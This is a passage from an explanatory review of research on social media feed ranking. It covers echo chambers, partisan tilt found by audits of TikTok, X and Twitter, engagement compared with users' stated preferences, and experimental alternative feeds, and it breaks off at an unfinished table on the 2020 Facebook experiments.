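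Mangold, Schoch and Stier (2024) provide the best evidence against this reassuring picture in *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*. They recorded the browsing of more than 7,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States in 2019, and separated political articles from sport, weather and other news. Audiences were much more divided for political articles than for other news. For political articles that Americans kept open for at least two minutes, the isolation index approached 0.3, a level researchers have traditionally taken as a sign of enclaves. In all six countries, one camp generally supplied more than three-quarters of the average person's political news. American conservatives came closest to being in an echo chamber.

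But these figures count the centre as a camp, so someone who reads only one moderate newspaper has a narrow diet without having a partisan one. Participants also read little political news. Over three months, at least half of them in each country never kept a political article open for two minutes, and someone who reads only two or three articles may easily find them all in the same place. Most people probably take in little political news online and get much of it from mainstream outlets that the other side also uses, though their overall mix is not necessarily balanced. A minority, which seems to be larger in the United States, probably reads a good deal, mostly from its own side.

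Short-video feeds may be different because they contain so little news. For *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 artificial accounts during the 2024 American election, which watched 217,064 different videos. Even the accounts that engaged only with news and politics received on average fewer than 0.3 news videos and about 1.6 political videos per session. A feed like that may leave people uninformed, but it is unlikely to surround them with one opinion. Established platforms also differ from each other. According to *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), earlier research found stronger segregation on Facebook than on Reddit, where even users with extreme leanings encountered people with a mix of views.

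Research from 2025 and 2026 has therefore raised the estimate of how divided Facebook's news audience was, but has not overturned the general pattern. The feeds it studied are older than its publication dates suggest. The Facebook figures that Braghieri and colleagues published in July 2026 are for 2019, long before X began using a model adapted from Grok to rank posts.

### Why exposure is not evidence of persuasion

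Most of these studies recorded what people saw or clicked but did not measure whether their opinions changed. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) notes that much of the YouTube research assumes that extreme recommendations would alter viewers' opinions. Partisan viewing and partisan attitudes would be correlated even if the videos persuaded nobody, because committed partisans look for partisan videos.

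Exposure to opposing views is just as hard to interpret. The political scientist Diana Mutz, whom Sandvig quotes, remarked that people who are very interested in politics see everything, sometimes to mock it or argue against it. A link from an opposing newspaper counts as cross-cutting exposure even if a friend posted it to mock it.

Chen and colleagues measured many participants' racial and gender resentment in 2018, two years before recording what they watched, so the recorded viewing cannot have caused the resentment they measured. But some of these people may have been watching similar channels well before 2018, when YouTube's recommendations were different, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the platform may already have radicalised the most susceptible viewers.

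## Does ranking favour one political side?

A feed could show all users mostly their own side and still treat the parties equally, or it could mix both sides for everyone while giving one more reach. Whether ranking favours one side is a question about equal outcomes, and nobody can answer it by looking at one person's feed. Companies can test it by comparing groups of real users, but outsiders usually have to simulate users, as in the sock-puppet audits of YouTube.

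### How a sock-puppet audit works

A typical audit has four steps:

1. Researchers open new accounts that are alike in everything except the feature they want to test, such as political leaning.
2. They train each account by having it follow chosen people or watch chosen videos. Some then check that the training worked, as *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) did by examining what TikTok recommended to its 25 accounts.
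3. They record what the platform recommends over days or weeks, and label the political side of each item.
4. They compare the results with a baseline, which might be an untrained account, an account trained on the other side, or a chronological feed.

The method's great advantage is that researchers control what the accounts do. If two accounts follow the same script after training and still get different feeds, their later choices can't be the reason. But the behaviour is artificial, since a program that watches every video for ten seconds doesn't act like a bored or angry person. The platform may also ignore what the program does. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) found that on TikTok's website, following an account seemed to have no effect, even for accounts that were not bots.

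As with the YouTube audits, the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an equal split, a feed that gives each party places in proportion to its posts appears to favour the party that posts more. Random labelling errors tend to make a real difference between the parties look smaller, while errors that lean one way can create a difference that doesn't exist.

Platforms also change while researchers study them. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months repeating earlier TikTok audits in early 2025. One of those audits had found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but in the repeat, watch time had the most influence. The researchers also found that measuring personalisation differently could reverse a finding.

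### Twitter's own experiment

The best evidence about Twitter came from inside the company. When it introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, Twitter kept a random group of users on a chronological feed, a so-called holdout group. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues used this group in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2022) to test how ranking affected the reach of elected politicians in seven countries. They calculated

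amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached − 1) × 100%.

If a party's tweets reached 3 per cent of people with the ranked feed and 2 per cent of people without it, the amplification would be 50 per cent. Rival parties can both be amplified, because ranking may give politicians space that would otherwise have gone to other subjects. Comparing the parties' amplification is therefore more informative than looking at either figure alone.

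In all of the seven countries except Germany, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* notes that in the United States, Republican members of Congress gained more from ranking than Democratic ones.

Twitter assigned users to the two groups at random, so both groups should have followed similar kinds of accounts and had the same tweets available. Users' choices and the supply of posts therefore can't easily explain the difference, which leaves ranking as the cause. But the experiment couldn't show why ranking had this effect, and its data came from 2020, two years before Elon Musk bought the company.

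### TikTok before the 2024 American election

TikTok's main feed has no natural chronological version, so Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, compared accounts they had trained on opposite parties. Each week from 30 April 2024, they set up 21 new accounts on separate phones, with ages between 22 and 24 and faked locations in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts then watched up to 400 videos, for one minute each, from either Democratic or Republican channels, which the researchers had paired by followers and likes. After a day's pause, each account watched the videos TikTok recommended, ten an hour, for up to ten seconds each. Three accounts a week, all in Georgia, skipped the training.

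Phones lost their connections and TikTok suspended some accounts, so only 323 of 567 attempts produced enough data. The team had planned to require 500 recommended videos per account but lowered the threshold to 150. The successful accounts watched 284,093 recommended videos, and about a quarter of these had English transcripts. Three large language models labelled the political ones as for a party, against a party or neutral, and the team used the majority label. In a test sample, the majority label for a video's stance matched the human coders' label 95.7 per cent of the time, according to an earlier version of the study (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*).

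Both kinds of trained account saw more content from their own side than from the other, but the gap was larger for Republican accounts. They received about 11.5 per cent more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs (the paper also gives 11.8). Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did. These figures are evidently percentage-point differences between shares of political videos. For example, if 40 of every 100 political videos shown to a Democratic account were aligned with the Democrats, about 51 or 52 of every 100 shown to a Republican account would be aligned with the Republicans.

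The details of the opposing content make this reading clearer:

| Share of recommendations | Democratic accounts | Republican accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the other party | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Attacks on the account's own party | 14.2% | 5.8% |
| Total from the opposing side | 17.1% | 8.1% |

Democratic accounts saw opposing content about twice as often, so the 7.5 per cent figure can't be a relative increase. The totals in the table differ by 9 points rather than 7.5, perhaps because the researchers averaged the accounts differently for the headline figure.

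Nearly all of that gap came from attacks. Both groups saw more attacks than praise, but TikTok showed Democratic accounts far more criticism of their own party than it showed Republican accounts of theirs. Much of the opposing content shown to Democratic accounts was about immigration, crime and foreign policy, while abortion stood out in the opposing content shown to Republican accounts. In the earlier version of the study, Democratic accounts received 27 per cent of the recommendations of Donald Trump's videos, while Republican accounts received 15 per cent of the recommendations of Kamala Harris's videos.

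It's unclear whether this helped Republicans. Their accounts had the more one-sided feed, and the attacks might have persuaded Democrats or just annoyed them. Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, said the study measured exposure and could not show that anyone's vote had changed (Dolan, 2026, *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*). Ge and colleagues also found that politics was only a small part of the feed during the same election.

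### Could popularity explain the TikTok result?

A ranking system that took no account of politics might still favour Republican videos if they were more popular. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues simulated feeds that depended only on public data. For each week, they drew random samples from the videos their accounts had seen so far, giving those with more likes a better chance of selection. They repeated this with views, shares, comments, follower counts and combinations of these measures, and also with extra weight for recent videos.

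The real feeds had a Republican skew of about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, roughly the sum of the 11.5-point and 7.5-point gaps. Every simulation produced a much smaller skew, and many leaned Democratic. (The paper counts 48 simulations in one place and 39 in another.) Republican videos led on some measures, but even their largest combined lead would have had to be 9.4 times as big to account for the skew in the real feeds.

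This is good evidence against popularity, as measured by public counts, as the explanation, but much weaker evidence against engagement-based ranking. TikTok's ranking depends partly on how long it expects each viewer to watch, which the company doesn't publish. Democrats could watch two videos with 10,000 likes each for very different lengths of time. The researchers found no sign in the comments that Democrats engaged more with the other side's videos than Republicans did, but someone can watch an attack on her party to the end without commenting.

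The training may also have contributed. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators, so TikTok may have responded to a taste for official politics in one group and for influencers in the other. Republican accounts also watched fewer training videos on average because some of their channels had posted fewer than 50, although the researchers adjusted for this.

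They also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing more content from their own side. This fits the audit but supports it only weakly, because the sample was not representative and respondents were recalling a year in which Trump had won the election.

### X in America and Germany

On X, the results depend on what kind of account the researchers create. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 accounts from early October to mid-November 2024. Equal numbers followed left-leaning media and politicians, right-leaning ones, a balanced selection, or nobody. None of the accounts liked, clicked or replied to anything.

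The accounts that followed nobody got a feed that leaned right. Among the 20 authors they saw most, right-leaning ones had 30 per cent of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13 per cent, when posts near the top of the feed are given more weight. Among the top 100 authors, the shares were 31 and 21 per cent. But the balanced accounts got a roughly even political mix from authors they did not follow. The default tilt might therefore matter mainly to new users, before X has much data on them.

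For the partisan accounts, Ye and colleagues adapted the measure from Twitter's experiment:

amplification = ((exposure in partisan accounts + 1) ÷ (exposure in balanced accounts + 1) − 1) × 100%.

Exposure means an author's weighted appearances per 1,000 posts, and adding 1 to each exposure prevents division by zero. An author with an exposure of 5 in left-leaning accounts and 3 in balanced ones scores 50 per cent. X boosted the authors it amplified by an average of 37 per cent for left-leaning accounts and 30 per cent for right-leaning ones. It therefore reinforced the left's leanings slightly more, even though its default feed leaned right. But the balanced accounts also had ranked feeds, so this measure would miss a tilt that affected every account equally.

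*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (Prama, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) used two new accounts that followed seven to nine politicians from each of eight parties. The researchers saved the top 35 posts every half hour for four weeks in January. The table shows each party's share of politicians' posts on X and its share of politicians' appearances in the "For You" feed.

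| Party | Posts written | Appearances in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 15.2% | 37.9% |
| BSW (left-wing populist) | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| CDU (centre right) | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Greens | 23.3% | 5.2% |
| SPD (centre left) | 12.5% | 1% |

The pattern partly reflects populism, since the BSW gained even more than the AfD relative to how much it posted. The baseline is also questionable, because it counts posts by 436 politicians when the accounts followed only 64 of them. If the AfD politicians among those 64 posted unusually often, a chronological feed would have favoured the AfD too.

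AfD posts also attracted more likes and reposts, especially after Musk publicly endorsed the party in December 2024. Prama and colleagues adjusted for engagement and still found that posts from the BSW, the AfD and the CSU (the CDU's conservative partner in Bavaria) appeared more often than expected. But their model explained only 7 per cent of the variation in appearances, of which party affiliation added about one percentage point. Posts also get more likes partly because they are shown more, so adjusting for likes may remove some of the tilt the researchers wanted to measure.

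Studies of real users avoid the problem of artificial behaviour. Bouchaud and colleagues' *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) found that ranking amplified far-left friends' tweets by about 22 per cent for far-left participants, with a margin of error from 5 to 43 per cent. In a 2023 experiment, Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed showed Americans more conservative content than its chronological feed did. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reviews earlier audits, including another that found a "small, but consistent skew toward right-leaning authors". The American evidence on X thus mostly suggests a tilt to the right, but its size varies with the account and the baseline.

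### What could cause a tilt?

None of these audits shows that a company deliberately favoured one side, and none rules it out. Yasir Zaki, another of the TikTok researchers, told Dolan that their study "documents a pattern in outcomes, not intent". A company may also favour one side without a partisan motive. Musk appeared more often than any other author in the German accounts' feeds, and Prama and colleagues cite reports that X had changed its algorithm to promote his posts. Even if X did so only to please its owner, the feed would still have carried more support for the AfD.

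Engagement is a plausible cause, particularly of the attacks seen on TikTok. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (Biswas, Sabet and Lin, 2025) found that toxic and partisan videos consistently drew more engagement. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified hostility towards the other side. But engagement may not always favour the right. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* cites earlier work by the same team that found a left-leaning skew in YouTube's American recommendations.

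The supply of posts could also differ. In the earlier version of the TikTok study, the 50 largest Republican channels had 87 million followers in total and the 50 largest Democratic ones had 67 million, but the Democratic channels had published far more videos and collected more likes. The researchers found these channels through their accounts' feeds, so they could not count videos that TikTok never recommended. Campaigns can also increase the supply artificially. Before Romania's 2024 presidential election, according to the same paper, researchers identified thousands of bot-like TikTok accounts promoting the pro-Russian candidate Călin Georgescu. An audit might detect the extra exposure but not whether it came from TikTok's ranking or from the campaign.

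Finally, a platform learns from its users. NYU's *What’s in your TikTok feed?* reports that, among real users, men were 12.5 per cent more likely than women to see Trump videos. All the accounts in the TikTok audit listed ages of 22 to 24, and young voters moved about ten points towards Trump between 2020 and 2024. If TikTok predicted the accounts' tastes from those of real users their age, it could have shown them more Republican videos without any rule about parties.

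An outside audit with enough accounts can rule out chance and the accounts' own later choices as causes, and it can test simple explanations such as public like counts. To separate the remaining causes, researchers would need company data on which posts were available for each feed and what the system predicted about them. Ideally, they would also have a random group of users with ranking turned off.

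## Does ranking by engagement give people what they want?

Social media companies say that engagement-based ranking serves their users. The psychologist Jason Burton, a critic of the practice, summed up their case in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* by saying that the algorithms just help people "find the content they want to see". The argument has some force, because reading and replying take time, so what people do with a feed is evidence of their tastes. Ranking by engagement also means that nobody at the company has to decide what is good for users. In Twitter's internal tests, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one.

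But people also reply to posts they can't stand. Dana, who supports rent control, might write three furious replies to a landlord's post without wanting to see more. A scoring formula that rewards predicted replies would still show her more posts like it. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about the opposing political group drew more engagement on Facebook and Twitter in the years before the 2020 election. This was a correlation, and the researchers could not tell who was engaging or how much the platforms' ranking had contributed.

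### What people do and what they say

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want. They usually trust revealed preferences more, because saying you want something doesn't commit you to anything, and people in surveys like to sound respectable. For example, someone who asks for more foreign news may never open any.

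Behaviour is a good guide to what people want when they choose deliberately and can see what they are choosing. On feeds, users often react to posts quickly and out of habit. And, as *The Missing Link* points out, they cannot choose articles for a quality they cannot see, such as whether anybody checked the facts. Ranking by engagement may still serve many of their other interests.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared the news that Americans aged 18 to 24 said they wanted with the posts they engaged with in a mock feed. Of the 38 people who used social media for news and passed the initial checks, only four showed no gap. The researchers interviewed 20 of the others. These participants wanted high-quality information but often engaged with posts from sources that the rating company NewsGuard considers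 unreliable. When they built a feed for an invented person, they chose more reliable sources but kept some entertaining posts. The researchers used an invented person so that participants would worry less about looking good, but participants may also have held someone else's feed to a higher standard than their own.

### Anger on Twitter in 2023

Smitha Milli and colleagues tested both kinds of preference on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The researchers shuffled the two sets together and asked, for each tweet, what its author seemed to feel, what the user felt on reading it, and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives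 the difference, in standard deviations, between the ranked and the chronological tweets.

| Ranked minus chronological | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | 0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets also contained more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 standard deviations). Users felt worse about the other side after reading them (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08).

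The last row of the table matters most for the companies' defence. Users liked the ranked selection very slightly better overall, so engagement is of some use as a guide to what they want. But Twitter's ranking chose political tweets that users wanted less than the ones they would have seen by default, even though the ranked feed as a whole kept people on the site for longer.

An effect of −0.18 is small by the usual rule of thumb, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. But they were probably not just reading anger into their opponents' tweets, because the researchers got similar results when the language model GPT-4 judged the authors' emotions. The ranked feed made people happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, on the theory that a company would want its users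 to come back in a good mood.

### Values on X in 2024

A person might reject a particular tweet and still approve of the feed's general character. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared X's feed with what users care about in life. A survey of 715 American X users, a nationally representative sample recruited in September and October 2024, measured how important they considered 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and pleasure, from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model trained on human judgements then identified the values expressed in posts.

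The researchers had collected both the "For You" feed and the posts available from followed accounts, so they could estimate which values made X more likely to promote a post. X's ranking most favoured posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and disfavoured posts about caring and dependability. The researchers compared this order with each user's own ranking of the values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

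| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X amplified, repeat study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values users thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (0.302 on average, with no difference between the parties), but X's selection from those accounts was mildly opposed to Democrats' values and nearly unrelated to Republicans'. Likes and reposts agreed with people's values in both parties, and only replies departed from them. The table therefore does not support the stronger claim in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

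Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of recorded engagement, but Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply 13.5 points, 27 times as many as a like. If the system's predictions match what people do, 100 actions would include 6.8 replies, worth about 92 points. The other 93 actions would be worth about 47 points if they were all likes, or 93 if they were all reposts. Replies would therefore supply roughly half to two-thirds of the points from replies, likes and reposts. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike and X then shows them more of the same.

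The evidence for this loop is thin. The personal engagement data consist of 961 actions by 149 people, of which 6.8 per cent, or about 65, were replies. The weights used in autumn 2024 may also have differed from those of 2023. The researchers seem to have compared every user with a single list of amplified values, estimated for the whole sample. If so, a feed that favoured conservative posts for everyone would produce the same gap between the parties, even if no one's replies affected their own feed. Epstein and colleagues present the loop as a possible mechanism that still needs to be tested by experiment.

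A statement by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gives it some support. After 404 Media reported the findings in August 2026, he said that the emphasis on replies was "no longer true", and that a boost for replies to friends' posts, made the month before, had cut ragebait to roughly a tenth of its earlier level. He gave no data, but if he is right, X ran something like the missing experiment, and changing the weight of replies changed how much provocation people saw. The change came too late to affect what the researchers measured in 2024.

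### Three feeds on Bluesky

Both teams had to study a company's ranking from outside. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) built their own feeds on Bluesky, a social network that resembles Twitter and lets anyone create a feed for its users. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans and randomly gave each one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed was chronological, another imitated the engagement-based ranking of X and Facebook, and the third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", reduced the reach of politically extreme users and of people who post a lot.

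The engagement-based feed contained much more outrage and politics than the chronological one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) puts the increase at about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3 per cent for political posts after the election, so the 80 per cent figure presumably describes outrage. Users of the engagement-based feed also came to think that people in their network were more hostile to the other party, especially after the election.

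Users also became worse at judging what other people considered acceptable, but the two accounts disagree about the direction of the mistake. Northwestern University quotes William Brady as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts". Kellogg Insight reports the opposite, that they thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. The second version is more likely to be right. Both accounts treat the result as a surprise, and it would not be surprising if people who saw more abuse concluded that others accepted it. The second version also fits Brady's explanation that toxic posts often start fights, which make the network look disapproving.

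The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one, and its users judged the norms more accurately. They also said they enjoyed Bluesky more, at least after the election. Northwestern University reports that the researchers designed the feed to show fewer toxic posts and more constructive ones, and their supplementary material describes filtering by both qualities, so the filter partly explains the drop in toxicity. Kellogg Insight attributes the calmer feed entirely to limiting extreme users, with no decision about content, but it is unclear how much of the drop came from that.

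The engagement-based feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with toxic or outraged posts, whichever feed they had. This counts against the claim that engagement reveals what users want. The software promoted posts that were getting responses on the network, and most of those responses came from a small, very active group, so a quiet user's feed could fill with outrage because of other people's preferences.

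Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers' imitation ranking may differ from the one X or Facebook uses. Still, the researchers assigned feeds at random, so the differences in content and perceived hostility came from the ranking rather than from whom participants had chosen to follow.

### How ranking changes what people post

All these comparisons treat the supply of posts as fixed, but authors can see which of their posts spread, and many will write more of that kind. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that research on whether feeds change their readers overlooks this effect.

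An experiment can miss the effect of ranking on what people post. Suppose 20 per cent of the posts on an app are hostile, and ranking raises their share to 30 per cent of what people see. Authors notice and write more hostile posts, until these make up 30 per cent of all posts. The chronological feed is now 30 per cent hostile and the ranked feed perhaps 40. A researcher who compares the two will find a difference of 10 percentage points, the same as before. But if the app had never ranked posts, both groups would have seen 20 per cent. Ranking has added 20 points to the ranked feed and 10 to the chronological feed, which was supposed to be an unaffected baseline.

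The same problem affects the Bluesky experiment's null result on posting. Participants' posts went to readers whose feeds the experiment had mostly left alone, so angry posts got no more attention than before. Participants might have imitated what they saw, but they had no new reward for doing so. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people would post if a whole platform changed its ranking.

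There is some evidence that people imitate the posts that engagement-based ranking shows them. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 people in a simulated social network. Engagement-based ranking filled the feed with moral, emotional and partisan posts, and participants overestimated how normal it was to post such things. This was linked to a greater intention to post them. Intentions in a simulation are weak evidence about behaviour, and no such change in posting appeared on Bluesky.

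The supply effect could explain why ranking might harm public debate even if experiments on readers find little. Experiments that change only some readers' feeds can't rule out this harm. Researchers could compare what people posted before and after a platform-wide change, such as X's new weight for replies to friends, but elections and other news would also affect what people post.

### Ranking by what users say they value

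If engagement is a poor guide to what people want from politics, platforms could ask them, and many already do, with "show less" buttons and survey questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using such answers in ranking can make people more likely to keep using a service. But platforms still rank mainly by engagement, because few users answer surveys and all of them produce clicks.

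Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based only on what people said they wanted. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the 20 or so that person had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before, which suggests that when people say what they want, they object to hostility mainly when it is aimed at their own side.

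The researchers could partly fix this by ranking the less hostile tweet higher when a user had rated two tweets equally. That version of the feed contained far fewer attacks on opponents and did not narrow to the user's own side. Both simulations drew on a tiny pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so the pool may have contained few civil posts by opponents.

Users can also state their values in general, which saves them from rating posts one at a time. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a feed with a slider for each of Schwartz's 19 values, running from −1 to 1. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, and then

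score = Σ (user's weight for a value × strength of that value in the post).

If a user gives caring a weight of 1 and dominance a weight of −0.5, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for dominance scores 1 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3. X's formula is also a weighted sum, but the company sets the weights and applies them to predicted actions instead of values.

In a first experiment, 141 X users saw two unlabelled versions of their own feed and tried to pick the one ranked by a value they held. They were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They easily recognised feeds ranked by "preservation of nature" but did no better than chance with "interpersonal conformity". In a second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those who moved more than one. Among people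 who could use all 19 sliders, their order of posts had almost no correlation with X's (0.06).

People can evidently steer such a feed, but it's unclear whether they would want to keep using it, since each person used it for a single session and the researchers tested recognition, not satisfaction. A feed ranked by values could also become an echo chamber. Schwartz's values have no party labels, but Ziv Epstein's results suggest that Democrats and Republicans rank them differently, so a feed that follows a person's values may end up following her party. Epstein told 404 Media that value echo chambers would be "a very scary and dark reality". Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can turn a value up or down compared with the rest of the population. That would help, but it would also overrule some of the preferences the system was built to respect.

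### Ranking by approval across political groups

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people on both sides of a political divide. Suppose 90 per cent of Democrats and 20 per cent of Republicans approve of one post, while 50 per cent of each party approve of another. If the two parties are the same size, the first post wins on total approval. One way to reward bridging is to multiply the two rates. The first post then scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the second 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the second wins.

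Burton and his colleagues tested this idea with short arguments on six topics. 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 posts. Another 1,000 people then gave their opinions before and after reading a feed of three posts. According to the University of Copenhagen, feeds of posts that both sides had approved increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. Feeds of posts popular with the reader's own side produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs of any method.

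Yet readers rated those one-sided feeds as more insightful. On Twitter, people had said they did not prefer the political posts in the ranked feed, but here they favoured the feed that left them most misinformed. The two results are compatible because Twitter's ranking rewarded replies of every kind, including angry ones, while Burton's personalised feed rewarded approval. Ranking by approval instead of replies might remove some of the anger but leave people more misinformed and content with their feeds.

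*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest field test. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension gave 9,386 Americans either the usual ranking on Facebook, X and Reddit or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fourth added posts that defied party stereotypes, and the fifth added news from a range of reliable outlets.

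Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, including a drop of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between the parties on the feeling thermometer. Only the alternative that also moved toxic posts down and the one that added news had statistically significant effects on their own. The version closest to ranking by approval across parties did not, so the experiment is weak evidence for bridging in that strict sense.

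According to the paper's subtitle, polarisation can be reduced "without Sacrificing Engagement". Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, objects that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. He speculates that X had become so infuriating that the new feed came as a relief. All three changes are under half a minute a day, which should mostly reassure the companies. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), an earlier experiment on X, likewise found no drop in likes and shares when researchers ranked hostile posts lower.

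Participants in the larger experiment reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, whereas users of the diversified feed on Bluesky enjoyed themselves more, so a less divisive feed is not always more pleasant. It may not be more truthful either. In the simulated network, a bridging algorithm removed so much moral and emotional content that participants underestimated how common some of it was. A system that requires approval from both sides will also tend to bury a complaint that only one party takes seriously, even if the complaint is correct.

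## Does changing the feed change what people think?

To learn whether Dana's feed has changed her mind about rent control, researchers would need to know what she would think today if she had had a different feed for the past few months, and nobody can observe that.

### Random assignment and intention to treat

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to two large groups and giving each group a different feed. The groups should then start with roughly the same mix of ages, parties and temperaments, and of traits that no survey measures. If their average opinions later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed is the likely cause.

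Some participants will ignore their assigned feed. It is tempting to leave them out of the analysis, but people who put up with an unfamiliar feed for two months may be more patient, or less interested in politics, than people who give up. Removing those who gave up would make the groups different again. Researchers therefore usually compare everyone according to the original assignment, and call the result the intention-to-treat effect:

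intention-to-treat effect = average outcome of everyone assigned to the new feed − average outcome of everyone assigned to the usual feed.

During the 2022 French presidential election, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues offered €80 to 1,117 Facebook users, randomly chosen from 2,246 volunteers, to deactivate their accounts for several weeks (*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, 2024). A survey company checked the accounts and sent reminders. Even so, only 35 to 38 per cent of the people who were supposed to have left said midway through that they had not looked at Facebook at all, though some may have misunderstood the question. The researchers kept all 1,117 in the comparison, so their results describe the effect of offering people money to leave, which is probably smaller than the effect of leaving. For example, if 40 per cent of a group left and the group's average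 rating of a party fell by 1 degree, the leavers' ratings must have fallen by an average of 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 degrees, assuming the offer made no difference to the people who stayed.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiments on feeds took place around the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta's researchers. The academics took no payment from Meta for the project and had the final say over the analysis, and the company could not block publication. Three of the experiments changed people's feeds for about three months.

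Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet their issue polarisation, affective polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

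According to *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, the study's supplementary material shows that people saw more political content from like-minded sources in the chronological feed than in the ranked one. They also saw more from mixed sources and fewer insults. Some of these changes might have pushed opinions in opposite directions and cancelled each other out.

In the second experiment, reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess and his colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and removed all reshared posts from the feeds of some of them. Users without reshared posts saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events by the end. Their political attitudes did not change measurably.

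The third experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo chamber theory most directly. Nyhan and colleagues studied 23,377 users. For about half of them, Facebook lowered the rank of all posts, political or not, from friends, pages and groups it had classified as sharing the user's politics.

| Share of what participants saw | Usual feed | Changed feed |
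|---|---|---|
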